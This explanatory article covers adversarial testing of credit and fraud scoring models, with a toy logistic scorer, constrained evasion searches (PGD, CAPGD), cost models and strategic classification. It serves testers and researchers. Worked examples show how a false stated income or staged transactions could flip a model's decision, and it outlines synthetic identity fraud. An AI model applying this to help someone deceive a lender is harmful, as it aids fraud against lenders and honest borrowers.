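# Adversarial testing of credit and fraud scoring models: synthetic applicants, feature-space attacks and the limits of anomaly detection

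## What is an adversarial example when the input is a loan application?

Adversarial testing of a credit or fraud model is a search for inputs that could occur in practice and that the model wrongly approves. It is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of how models behave when someone chooses the inputs to make them fail. Much of that field grew up around image recognition, where a researcher alters some pixels of a photograph and a classifier mislabels it. Banks, card companies and online lenders use models whose input is a row of a table, with values such as income, loan amount and number of missed payments. Most of the field's vocabulary also applies to tables, but its central definition, that of an adversarial example, transfers poorly.

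### How a scoring model reaches a decision

A scoring model turns facts about an applicant or a transaction, called features, into a numerical score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, cite a review of peer-to-peer lending (platforms that connect borrowers directly with lenders) that sorts features into demographic variables, financial history, employment and income, loan characteristics, and economic conditions. In credit, the score is usually an estimate of how likely the borrower is to default. Lenders have long computed it with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Many now use neural networks or large collections of decision trees, which can pick up patterns that a weighted sum misses but are harder to inspect.

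A toy scorer with two features is enough to follow the whole path from application to decision:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = −3 + 6r + 0.8D

Here p is the estimated probability of default, r is total yearly instalments divided by the applicant's stated yearly income, and D is the number of past delinquencies (missed or late payments). The lender rejects the application when p is 0.20 or more.

Suppose an applicant states an income of 40,000, has one past delinquency, and wants to borrow 20,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month. The standard formula for a loan with equal payments gives a monthly instalment of 20,000 × 0.01 / (1 − 1.01^(−36)) = 664.29. Twelve instalments total about 7,971, so r = 0.199. Then z = −3 + 1.196 + 0.8 = −1.004 and p = 0.268, and the model rejects the application. Without the delinquency, p would be 0.141 and the model would approve the loan.

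The model can approve a borrower who then defaults or reject one who would have repaid, and these errors rarely cost the lender the same amount. On the toy loan, the 36 instalments add up to about 23,914, so a lender that rejects a good borrower loses at most 3,914 in interest, before its own funding and running costs. A borrower who never pays costs it 20,000. The threshold depends on the lender's view of the ratio between these losses. A threshold of 0.20 is the break-even point if a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, because a 20% chance of losing four units balances an 80% chance of gaining one.

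Fraud models face a similar imbalance, but the cost of a missed fraud varies widely because it is roughly the amount of the transaction. A false alarm blocks an honest customer, and Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) warn in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that anti-fraud procedures can make payments so cumbersome that they threaten the online business they protect. Some attackers try to provoke false alarms to jam a system, but the attackers who matter for lending want the other error, a wrong approval.

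### What the attacker does, and what the attacker knows

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an adversary deliberately crafts to cause a classification mistake. The attacker starts with a record whose true class is not the one they want, which in credit is usually an application that the model correctly rejects. They then alter the record until the model puts it in the class they want. If the toy applicant states an income of 60,000 instead of 40,000, r falls to 0.133 and p to 0.197, and the model approves the application even though the applicant's ability to repay has not changed.

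This is a targeted attack because only one wrong answer helps the applicant. The adversary may be a criminal, but it may also be the lender's own test team, probing a model before release. Kireev and colleagues note that people whom a classifier harms, for instance by invading their privacy, can also use adversarial examples as a means of redress.

This kind of attack, which changes the model's input at decision time but not the model itself, is called evasion. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds records to the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. One variety plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally on most inputs but gives the wrong answer whenever a particular pattern appears. Lunghi and colleagues consider poisoning a minor worry for fraud detection, because outsiders generally cannot reach the training set and would have to inject an enormous number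 of transactions to shift a model trained on everything a payment system processes. The same probably holds for credit. A lender trains its model on its own past loans, so a poisoner would have to obtain many of those loans and wait months or years for each to be marked as repaid or defaulted, whereas evasion needs only one application.

How hard evasion is depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals. For the toy scorer, these are the numbers −3, 6 and 0.8 and the threshold, which are enough to work out on paper which incomes lead to approval. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit records and observe the output. Kireev and colleagues let their black-box attacker see the score, so each query shows whether a change helped and by how much. Other attacks use only the decision, which Lunghi and colleagues call the most realistic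 setting for many machine-learning services. This setting also looks closer to the position of a loan applicant, who typically learns only yes or no. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and may know the type of model but not its weights, or may hold part of the training data.

A black-box attacker can also query the target many times, train a surrogate model to imitate its outputs, and run a white-box attack on the surrogate. Attacks often transfer from one model to another, so a record that works against the surrogate is likely to work against the original. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects a lender less than one might expect. A lender's testers have access to the model itself, so they need a surrogate only to find out what an outsider could do with one.

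All of these attacks search the feature space, the set of numerical records that the model can take as input. Each feature is one dimension, and each record is a point. But an applicant can't enter r = 0.133 on a form, because the ratio r is computed from a stated income and a loan contract, and D comes from a credit file that other companies keep. The documents, accounts and actions behind the features make up the problem space. The gap between the two spaces is wide in fraud detection, where, as Lunghi and colleagues explain, models mostly use aggregated features, which are computed from many transactions to capture how a customer normally behaves. A fraudster who wants to change such a feature has to make transactions, and a single purchase may move several features at once, some in the wrong direction. A point in feature space that fools the model is therefore only a candidate adversarial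 example until someone shows that real documents or actions would produce it.

### Why the definition from images fails

For images the usual definition fits on one line. Let x be a picture, f the classifier and δ a change to the pixels. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ < ε

where ‖δ‖ is a measure of the size of the change (the largest change to any pixel, say, or the ordinary straight-line distance between the two pictures) and ε is a small limit. The limit stands in for human eyesight. If the change is small enough, the two pictures look alike, so they show the same thing, so a classifier that gives them different names must be wrong about at least one.

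The substitution is imperfect even for pictures. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) cites research on image similarity that found that a rotated photograph can look almost the same to a person but lie far from the original by this measure, while some pictures that lie close together differ in meaning. With pictures, though, anyone can still check by looking.

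People can't judge whether a change to tabular data is imperceptible as they can with an image. Ballet and colleagues give two reasons. Features are not interchangeable as pixels are, and while most people can tell what a picture shows and whether someone has tampered with it, it takes an expert to read a row of financial data. Kireev and colleagues give the example of a fraud detector with only two inputs, the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. There is no sensible way to say whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible.

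One difficulty is that the features have different units. In the toy record, raising the income by 1 and lowering the delinquencies by 1 are numerically equal changes, but the first leaves p unchanged to four decimal places, while the second lowers it from 0.268 to 0.141 and turns a rejection into an approval. Researchers routinely rescale the columns, for example by dividing each by its typical spread. This makes the numbers comparable, but it is a statistical convention and doesn't show which false entry a loan officer would notice or which one an applicant could get away with.

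Categorical features are worse because they can't change by a small amount. For example, a person rents a home or owns one. If an analyst codes renting as 0 and owning as 1, the distance between them is 1, but if the analyst codes them as 0 and 10, the distance is 10.

The attacker also cannot change some fields. An attacker can change every pixel of a digital image, but an applicant cannot edit a delinquency that a credit bureau has on file. Features that the attacker can change are called mutable, and the rest immutable. Niewzwaag and colleagues, for instance, confine their attacks to features that the applicant could alter. An image-style attack without this restriction can use up its whole allowance of changes on immutable features.

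Some altered records could not exist. Any combination of whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255 is a valid picture, but many combinations of values in a table are impossible. Setting D to 0.5 in the toy record brings p just below 0.20, so the model approves, but D counts delinquencies and must be a whole number. Or suppose a lender's table stores the instalment in its own column. Lowering it from 664.29 to 663.29 is a tiny change by any distance measure. If the amount, rate and term stay the same, however, the record contradicts the formula used to calculate the instalment, and a simple arithmetic check would catch it. Ballet and colleagues round altered values and keep each feature within the range found in the data. This rules out a negative age but does not enforce rules that tie several columns together. Such rules are called domain constraints, and an altered record that flips the decision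 while obeying all of them is a feasible flip.

Ballet and colleagues adapt the image definition to tabular data. They keep imperceptibility as the goal but define it relative to an expert who reviews the file and checks some fields more closely than others. Their measure multiplies the change in each feature by a weight for that feature's importance, then takes the size of the resulting vector. In their illustration, the expert would notice a changed salary but not a changed number of pets. The idea is sensible, but it has several of the difficulties described above. They modelled the expert by the correlation between each feature and the outcome, which is a guess about what experts look at. In their experiments they also treated discrete features as continuous and dropped categorical features with no natural order, so the measure applies to the features that most resemble pixel values.

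Kireev and colleagues limit an attack by what it costs the attacker and drop the requirement that changes be imperceptible, because an attacker who gets a fraudulent $2,000 payment past the detector does better than one who gets $200 past it, however visible the change.

Which view is right depends largely on whether a person reads the application. If an underwriter reads each file, an attack has to get past that reader, and the constraint Ballet and colleagues describe is real. In a fully automated process, the attacker has no reader to deceive. The European Union's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk and requires human oversight, as Niewzwaag and colleagues note, but a person can oversee a system without reading every application, so it would be odd for a definition to assume that someone does. Cost seems a safer basis for the definition, and a lender can still count the risk of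 discovery as one of the attacker's costs.

Another difference, which may be the most important, is that an altered loan record does not itself show whether the model made a mistake. An altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the model's error is visible in the picture. The toy record with an income of 60,000 is identical to that of an honest applicant who earns 60,000, whom the model may be right to approve. To find the lie, a tester would have to compare the record with a payslip. A feasible change can also flip the decision without being an attack. If the first applicant had kept to the true income and asked for 13,000 instead of 20,000, p would have been 0.194 and the model would have approved the loan, which really would have been safer, with smaller instalments. Kireev and colleagues do not require an altered record to keep its true class, because they consider any feasible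 change that gets the attacker what the attacker wants to be a threat. This is reasonable for counting threats, but a tester who wants to count wrong approvals also needs to know whether the borrower became a better risk.

### Synthetic applicants and synthetic identities

A synthetic applicant is a record that describes no actual applicant and is used only for testing. A tester makes one by altering a real record, as with the toy applicant's income, or by drawing a whole record from a generator, a model trained to produce rows that resemble real ones.

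The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* presents a definition developed by a group of 12 fraud experts. Under this definition, someone commits synthetic identity fraud by combining pieces of personal information into an invented person or organisation and using it dishonestly, for money or some other personal benefit. The core elements are a name, a date of birth and a Social Security number or other government identifier. An address, a phone number or an email account adds credibility. Some people use synthetic identities to borrow money they don't intend to repay. Others have no plan to default, but are hiding a bad credit history or need a bank account or a flat that they cannot get under their own details.

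TransUnion's *The New Plan to Combat Synthetic Identity Fraud* puts US lenders' exposure to synthetic identities at $2.4 billion at the end of June 2026. An earlier TransUnion report, *The Impersonation Epidemic Drives Costly Fraud Attacks* (2026), defines exposure as the total credit available to these identities across car loans, bank cards, retail cards and unsecured personal loans, so the figure does not measure losses. It leaves out other kinds of credit, so the true exposure could be higher. TransUnion is a credit bureau that also sells fraud detection, and its estimate can include only identities it has recognised as synthetic.

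Testers can use synthetic applicants to study synthetic identity fraud. Fraudsters often open and service accounts under a synthetic identity for some time to build a believable history. By the time they apply for a large loan, the application's features may look like those of a good customer. This is evasion through the problem space, because the fraudsters produced those features by making real payments. A tester can imitate the resulting record with a synthetic applicant and check whether the model would approve it, without opening an account or deceiving anyone.

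Some lenders use other tools besides the score to deal with such records. One option is an anomaly detector, a second model that flags records unlike those seen before but does not judge credit risk. A lender might add one in the hope that altered or invented applications contain unusual combinations of values, which a scoring model cannot flag because it is built only to estimate default.

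## Which changes to an application are possible, and what do they cost?

A test that ignores domain constraints and immutable features produces many altered records that evade the model but pose no real threat. Before searching, the tester therefore has to specify which changes are possible and decide how to measure their size.

### The constrained problem

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, did this for BGL BNP Paribas, a Luxembourg bank whose model approves overdrafts (payments that take an account below zero). Let x0 be the seed record, f the model's decision (0 or 1), M the set of mutable features and φ a formula that lists the domain constraints. The tester looks for

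x* = the record x with the smallest ‖x − x0‖

such that

- f(x) = 1 − f(x0),
- x and x0 both satisfy φ,
- x has the same value as x0 for every feature outside M.

The tester wants the record nearest to the seed that gets the opposite decision, could exist, and differs from the seed only in features the attacker can change. The definition used for images includes the opposite decision and the distance, but not the other two conditions. Requiring the seed to satisfy φ as well gives the tester a simple way to check the rules, because a rule that many genuine applications break is probably wrong.

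The toy applicant's full record has six columns: income 40,000, loan amount 20,000, monthly rate 1%, term 36 months, instalment 664.29 and one delinquency. Income, amount and term are mutable. The delinquency and the rate, which the lender sets, are not. The applicant does not choose the instalment, but it has to count as mutable, and the constraint then determines its value. If a tester froze it at 664.29, the term could not change on its own, because the instalment would no longer fit the new term.

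Ghamizi and colleagues call the distance between the original and altered records a good first indication of the effort an attack takes. But a fraudster cares more about money than about keeping the changes small, and the paper's search also rewards a larger overdraft.

### Rules that every possible record obeys

The formula φ joins any number of conditions with "and". Each condition either restricts a feature to a list of values or compares it with a number or an arithmetic expression in other features. These two kinds of condition can express most of the constraints needed for a financial table.

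The simplest rules are bounds, such as that an income cannot be negative. Categories need a list of permitted values, such as the whole numbers from 1 to 10 for a bank's internal risk level. Many models store a category as a group of columns, one for each option, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others (one-hot encoding). An attack that treats these columns as ordinary numbers can produce a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard, as Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *FraudBench*, a benchmark for attacks on fraud and credit models.

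General-purpose attacks often produce values that a field cannot hold. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) ran three such attacks on German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan applications with 20 features each. Depending on the attack, between 1.6% and 87% of the resulting values were invalid. They corrected these by rounding whole-number fields, setting negative amounts to zero, and putting a 1 in the column with the highest value in each one-hot group.

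Correcting fields one at a time does not enforce rules that link columns. Some of these rules are inequalities. A borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts, and a payment is an overdraft only if it exceeds the balance. Others are equations. In the overdraft example, the debt rate equals monthly repayments divided by monthly income, so changing one of the three numbers requires changing at least one other.

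The instalment formula is the richest of these links. Zeng and colleagues enforce it on public records from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender. For a loan of L at monthly rate i over n months, the instalment A is

A = L · i(1 + i)^n / ((1 + i)^n − 1)

The formula comes from setting the loan L equal to the present value of its repayments and solving for A. A payment k months away is worth A/(1 + i)^k today, and adding up these values for k = 1 to n gives A(1 − (1 + i)^(−n))/i. A program that checks the rule has to allow for little more than rounding to the nearest cent.

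Testers can only write accurate constraints for data they understand. One of the card-fraud datasets in *FraudBench* has columns that its publishers scrambled to protect customers, so no one can write meaningful rules for them. Ghamizi and colleagues could not disclose the bank's features or constraints. Testers will count impossible records as successful attacks if they leave out a real constraint, and will miss workable attacks if they add a false one.

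### What the applicant can change

An applicant may be unable to produce a record even if it obeys every rule. The toy record would still be consistent without its delinquency, but the applicant cannot remove the delinquency from their file. Zeng and colleagues therefore check separately whether a record could exist (feasibility) and whether the attacker could produce it (capability). They assume that a borrower can influence the loan amount, stated income, purpose and term, but not credit-bureau records or the platform's internal features. In the Luxembourg system, only 16 of the 46 features are mutable, so an attack's chance of success depends heavily on the 30 values it inherits from the seed.

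Which features count as changeable depends on assumptions about the attacker, and researchers make different assumptions even on the same data. On the German Credit dataset, Cartella and colleagues treated four of the 20 features as fixed: credit history, age, personal status and sex, and other debtors or guarantors. In *Attacking Machine Learning Models for Social Good*, Belavadi, Zhou and colleagues allowed changes to only six: the loan's duration, amount and purpose, savings, other instalment plans, and the applicant's telephone. Their attacker is an applicant who wants to overturn an unfair rejection by legal means. They note that lying about income may be illegal, while opening a free bank account to improve one's score is acceptable.

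They record these judgements in a table of costs for each feature. Keeping a value has zero cost, a permitted change has a chosen cost, and a forbidden change has infinite cost. The cost can also depend on the direction of the change, so that getting a telephone is permitted at some cost but giving one up is forbidden. A permitted change can still be dishonest. Changing the stated purpose flipped 20% of 125 rejected applications, more than changing any other single field in their experiment, but an applicant who says the money is for repairs and then buys a car has lied, just like one who invents a salary.

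### Three changes to one application

The toy scorer rejects the original application at p = 0.268 because it approves only applications with p below 0.20. Suppose the lender offers terms of 36 and 60 months. Each of the following changes is enough for approval.

| Change | r | p | Obeys the rules? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instalment lowered to 450, nothing else altered | 0.135 | 0.199 | No | No such loan exists |
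| Income stated as 60,000 | 0.133 | 0.197 | Yes | No |
| Term of 60 months, instalment 444.89 | 0.133 | 0.198 | Yes | Yes |

Lowering only the instalment is not an attack on the lending process, because no applicant can obtain such a loan. If the record still reached the model and was approved, the lender would learn that its software accepts instalments without recomputing them, a fault worth fixing in the checks around the model rather than in the model itself.

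Falsely stating an income of 60,000 is an attack because the record is valid but the borrower is no more likely to repay. The attack would also work with a stated income as low as about 58,780.

The longer loan term is harder to classify because the applicant tells no lie and accepts a contract that the lender offers. It could still count as a threat under the broad definition of Kireev and colleagues, which includes any feasible change that serves the adversary. Whether the lender should worry depends on how the change affects the risk.

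### Gaming a score or changing the risk

Research on strategic classification looks at how people adapt to a model when they know how it decides. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) defines gaming as conduct that gives someone an unintended advantage "while not dishonest or against the rules". In its example, a school finds that pupils from homes with many books do better, so it starts to use the number of books in admissions. Parents respond by filling an attic with books that nobody reads. The child is no better prepared, and the number of books loses its value as a predictor. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their goal.

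They turn this into a game with two players. The decision-maker, called Jury, publishes a classifier f that outputs +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The other player, Contestant, has a true record x and can present a different record y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant chooses the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

A rejected contestant gains 2 by going from −1 to +1, so they switch to the cheapest accepted record if it costs less than 2 and otherwise keep their own. Jury's payoff is the share of people whose final decision matches the true class of their original record. The model thus assumes that changing a record does not change the person's true class. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) makes this assumption explicit for individuals who merely game their features.

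The false income fits the mathematics of this game if forging evidence and risking discovery count as its cost, although gaming as Hardt and colleagues describe it doesn't include lying. Choosing the 60-month term is gaming only if it leaves the borrower's real risk unchanged. The risk may well fall, since smaller payments are easier to meet. But the borrower could also lose a job during the extra 24 months, and still owes about 9,450 when the 36-month loan would have ended. The toy scorer cannot account for these effects because it uses only r and D. A lender could compare default rates on long and short loans with the same r, though people who choose long terms may already differ from those who choose short ones. If the risk falls, the approval is correct and the test has found no fault. If it doesn't, the applicant has exploited a missing feature without lying, and the fix is to add the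 term to the model.

The game also suggests a defence, which is to move the threshold to allow for gaming. Suppose a school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, admission is worth 2 units to parents, and every 25 extra books cost them one unit. Parents will buy up to 49 books, since 50 would cost as much as admission is worth. A school that demands 150 books therefore admits exactly the families it wanted. Hardt and colleagues prove that a threshold of this kind is optimal whenever the cost is separable, meaning that each record can be assigned a number and the cost of moving to another record is the increase in that number, or zero if it falls.

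This defence also makes some people who deserved acceptance anyway spend money to get it. For example, a family with 110 books must now buy 40 more to be accepted. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* adds that making a classifier more robust to gaming widens the gap between what disadvantaged and advantaged groups must spend.

The theory also assumes that the decision-maker knows the cost function, and few lenders could write one down. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) drops that assumption and lets the learner adjust by watching how people respond over many rounds. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) describes separability as a strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement. Hardt and colleagues show that without separability, even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational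 Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a locally optimal classifier is hard to find. For a tester, this work remains useful for its distinction between a change in the record and a change in the borrower.

### How large is a change?

The constrained problem asks for the smallest change, so the answer depends on the ruler. The usual choice is an Lp distance. Because p already stands for the probability of default, let q be the exponent:

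‖δ‖_q = (|δ₁|^q + |δ₂|^q + …)^(1/q)

With q = 1 this is the sum of the sizes of the changes, with q = 2 it is the ordinary straight-line distance, and as q grows without limit it approaches the size of the largest single change.

Testers first rescale each feature, often to run from 0 to 1. Suppose incomes in the lender's data run from 0 to 200,000 and instalments from 0 to 2,000, and the two terms become 0 and 1. The straight-line size of the false income is 20,000/200,000 = 0.100, and the size of the impossible instalment is 0.107. The honest change of term has a size of 1.006, because it also moves the instalment. This is about ten times the size of the false income, and a tester who allowed each feature to move by at most 0.1 would admit only the false income. Zeng and colleagues also use a budget of 0.1 per feature, in differently scaled units, and describe it as a first stress test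 that does not model what an attack costs in money.

The importance-weighted distance of Ballet and colleagues can reverse the order of the two changes. If a reviewer cares about income (weight 0.8), less about the instalment (0.2) and very little about the term (0.05), the false income has a weighted distance of 0.080 and the longer term 0.055. On four credit datasets, their attack's changes were on average 1.7 times as large in plain distance as those of DeepFool, an attack from image research, but smaller in weighted distance on every dataset. This shows that the attack can favour features with low weights. Ballet and colleagues did not ask any loan officers whether they would overlook the changes.

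Their weights come from how strongly each feature correlates with the outcome, so a single number has to represent both what the model uses and what a person checks. Cartella and colleagues separate the two. For each field they ask whether human investigators check it, and how important it is to the model, on a scale v. The weight on a change is

- α + βv if people check the field,
- β(1 − v) if they do not,

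where α and β are constants between 0 and 1. Changing a checked field that the model relies on is the most expensive option. Changing an unchecked field that the model relies on is the cheapest, and that is where an attack gets the most effect for the least attention. With this measure, one attack on 82 rejected German Credit applications altered 214 checked fields instead of 592. Two other attacks improved much less, from 554 to 465 and from 159 to 133.

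In one case, changing a single field, the status of the applicant's current account, lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127, below the threshold of 0.192. But if the account is with the lender, the applicant may be unable to misstate its status. The measure reflects how likely a person is to notice a change, and is a poor guide to how hard the change is to make. Cartella and colleagues also had to assume which 10 of the 20 features investigators check. A bank could instead use a record of what its own staff check.

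### What a change costs and what it earns

Money avoids much of this trouble because it has the same unit for every feature. Kireev and colleagues define a cost c(x0, x) that is zero if nothing changes and can otherwise take any form. It may differ by direction, since claiming a higher income may require false evidence while claiming a lower one requires none. It may also add up across features, so that changing more of them costs more. They then define the gain g(x), which is what the attacker receives if the attack succeeds, and the utility

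u(x) = g(x) − c(x0, x)

The attacker goes ahead only if the utility is at least some margin τ (tau), which is zero or more.

Suppose someone who plans never to repay wants 20,000. Supporting a false income costs 1,000, and the lender catches three such lies in ten. The expected gain is 14,000 and the utility 13,000, so the attack is worth making. For a loan of 1,000 with the same costs, the expected gain is 700 and the utility −300. A test with a fixed cost limit cannot distinguish these cases, since a limit of 500 would classify both loans as safe and a limit of 1,500 would classify both as under threat. If the gain stays the same whatever the attacker changes, the utility rule gives each seed record its own budget, equal to its gain minus τ. The game of Hardt and colleagues has a similar form, but it values acceptance at 2 units for everyone.

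A lender rarely knows what forged evidence costs. Kireev and colleagues argue that a lower bound is enough, because a system that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. The bound must still be correct, and the lender may need to reduce it when forgery gets cheaper.

The lender influences these costs. Moving to 60 months costs an honest applicant about 2,779 in extra interest, while the lie is assumed to cost 1,000, so without checks lying is the cheaper way to get the same approval. Chong (2016), in *Applications of Credit Scoring Models*, models lending as a contest between a borrower, who bears the cost of making a clever lie, and a lender, who bears the cost of verifying what borrowers report. Depending on the two costs, lying may be unprofitable, lying may be profitable while checking is not, or the lender may do best to check occasionally. In Chong's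 simulations some spending on verification is profitable, although fraudulent applicants can still adjust their lies to get past it. Adding features to a model can reduce its accuracy if some borrowers lie about them. Determining which of these cases applies to a given lender would require data on how real borrowers lie.

### From numbers back to actions

Everything so far treats an attack as a change to a row of numbers. For a field on a form that is nearly the whole story, since the applicant types a figure and the figure enters the table. Other features come from a calculation that nobody can simply run backwards. Pierazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, analyse this case. Let z be the real object, such as an account with its history, and let m be the calculation that turns it into features, so that x0 = m(z). An attacker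 acts on the account and turns it into T(z). The new features are

m(T(z)) = x0 + δ + η

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η collects the side effects, features that move only because the real action moved them.

Suppose a card has 20 purchases of 50 in the past month and none today. A detector uses the monthly average, today's number of purchases, and the ratio of a new purchase to the average. A thief wants to spend 600, which is 12 times the average. In feature space, the thief can raise the average to 100, which lowers the ratio to 6, and leave everything else unchanged. With real transactions, the thief could raise the average to 100 by making five purchases of 300, which bring the month's total to 2,500 over 25 purchases. As side effects, today's count rises from 0 to 5 and the day's spending reaches 1,500 before the purchase of 600, which the detector may score as more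 suspicious than the original ratio. Even if the five purchases go unnoticed, the thief has little need for the sixth, having already spent more than the intended 600.

Some feature changes match no change the applicant can make to the underlying data. A customer can add a purchase but can't remove one from the history, so the only way to lower a monthly count is to wait. Calculating features also discards information. All three changes to the toy application produce a ratio r between 0.132 and 0.136, so no one could tell from r alone whether the applicant lied, borrowed for longer or submitted nonsense.

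Network security has the same difficulty. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that attackers usually can't apply feature-space attacks directly, because they must translate the altered features back into real traffic. It also criticizes researchers for seldom checking whether the altered traffic still does harm. A tester of fraud models should likewise check whether the altered fraud is still profitable. Attackers have an easier start with credit applications, because fields such as stated income need no translation.

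A search in feature space is useful even when its results are hard to translate into a real application. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists. A tester who shows that no feasible change in feature space flips the model's decision has therefore ruled out a real attack, provided that the search was exhaustive and the constraints were no stricter than those a real attacker faces. The second condition is easy to violate. Ghamizi and colleagues treat features that aggregate data over time as immutable, which is reasonable for a person making one request today. But someone who builds up an account over many months, as fraudsters do with synthetic identities, can change those features. To cover that attacker, a tester has to let the aggregates vary and account for the transactions and waiting time each change would require.

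## How does an attack find a change that flips the decision?

The constrained problem defines the record a tester wants but not how to find it. Trying every possible record would take too long. If each of the 16 mutable features in the Luxembourg overdraft model could take only ten values, a seed record would have 10^16 variants, and a computer that scored a million of them a second would need more than 300 years. An attack therefore needs information about which changes are worth trying. Depending on the attacker's access, this can be the slope of the score, the score itself, the split points inside a set of decision trees, or only the model's yes-or-no decision.

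The algorithms below date from 2024 or earlier, but their restrictions on the search also appear in 2026 work by Niewzwaag and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues.

### Following the slope of the score

The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one for each feature, that give how fast the score rises as that feature rises. Logistic regression and neural networks have gradients that software can compute exactly, but only for someone with white-box access. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack from image research, uses them to lower the default probability p:

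1. Compute the gradient of p at the current record.
2. Move a short distance in the direction that lowers p fastest.
3. If the record is now farther from the seed than the perturbation budget ε, pull it back to that distance.

In symbols, each round computes

x_(k+1) = P(x_k − η∇p(x_k))

where ∇p is the gradient, η (eta) sets the length of the step, and P is the pull-back, known as a projection. The attack repeats this for a fixed number of rounds.

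Suppose the toy scorer reads income and the instalment from their own columns and computes r from them, and the attack divides income by 200,000, the instalment by 2,000 and delinquencies by 10. Since p always moves in the same direction as z, the attack can use the slopes of z to choose its direction. At the seed record, these are −5.98 for income, +3.60 for the instalment and +8.00 for delinquencies. Delinquencies have the steepest slope, but they are the only one of the three features that the applicant cannot change. An unrestricted first step of length 0.05 would remove about 0.38 of a delinquency. A mutability mask prevents this by setting the slope of every immutable feature to zero.

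With the mask, each step raises the income and lowers the instalment. Two steps are enough for approval, but the resulting instalment is 550.58, while the loan's amount, rate and term still require 664.29. Constraint repair corrects this after every step by recomputing the instalment from the other columns.

| Step | Income, no repair | Instalment, no repair | p, no repair | Income, with repair | Instalment, with repair | p, with repair |
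|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 664.29 | 0.268 | 40,000 | 664.29 | 0.268 |
| 1 | 48,567 | 612.70 | 0.216 | 48,567 | 664.29 | 0.229 |
| 2 | 56,403 | 550.58 | 0.183 | 56,639 | 664.29 | 0.205 |
| 3 | | | | 64,249 | 664.29 | 0.189 |

Repair undoes each step's change to the instalment and keeps only the change in income. The search takes one more step than it would without repair, but the record it finds could exist. The search also raises income further than necessary, since a stated income of about 58,780 would have flipped the decision. To find the smallest change, a tester can move the income back towards the seed's value and stop just before the decision reverts.

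The search never changes the loan amount in this run because the toy scorer doesn't use it directly. Its slope is therefore zero, even though a smaller loan would lower the instalment. The tester can fix this by calculating the instalment from the loan amount instead of treating it as a separate column. Each unit taken off the loan then lowers the instalment by 0.0332, which gives the loan amount a nonzero slope, and the search can reach approval by cutting the loan to just under 13,610. Many real models use the amount and the term directly, so both have slopes from the start.

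### Building the constraints into the search

Recomputing one column can't enforce every rule. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) addresses this with constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD), an attack whose search includes a penalty for each rule. The penalty is zero if the record obeys the rule and grows as the record gets further from obeying it. The rule a = b has the penalty |a − b|, and the rule a ≤ b has the penalty max(0, a − b). CPGD adds the penalties of two rules if both must hold, and uses the smaller penalty if only one has to.

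For example, a loan may run for 36 or 60 months, and a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts. For a term of n months, the penalty is

min(|n − 36|, |n − 60|) + max(0, open accounts − total accounts)

A record with a term of 40 months, 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 6: 4 because the term is 4 months from 36, and 2 because the open accounts exceed the total by 2. The attack then lowers the default probability and the penalties together. Gradient search can get stuck with this formula. At 40 months, the penalty falls towards 36, so a search that starts at 36 and takes short steps keeps returning there. A search reaches 60 only if a step carries it past 48 or it starts above 48.

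Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, found that CPGD rarely succeeded and built a stronger version, constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD). It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step length if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the objective, or if neither the step length nor the best result has changed since then. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with one quarter of the previous move, and this momentum keeps the record from zigzagging. After every move, the attack repairs the record by recalculating any feature that a rule defines by an equation. It runs once from the seed and once from a random record within the budget, in case every short path from the seed leads to impossible records.

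The main credit test used Lending Club loans, with 19 features fixed and 10 rules linking columns. All of these loans had been funded, so a "rejected application" here means a loan that defaulted and that the model flagged as a default. Before any attack, five neural networks correctly flagged between 66% and 70% of the defaulted loans. CPGD didn't lower this figure on any of them. CAPGD lowered it from 68.3% to 0.2% on one network, but only from 66.4% to 55.5% on another.

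Part of that gap may come from how short the runs were. Both attacks ran for ten rounds, and at that length CPGD's published schedule makes each step a tenth as long as the one before. If the steps follow that schedule, the attack can travel only about 11% of the way to the edge of its budget (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on). The comparison shows that CAPGD is much better at finding flips quickly, but it is weaker evidence of what CPGD could do in a longer run.

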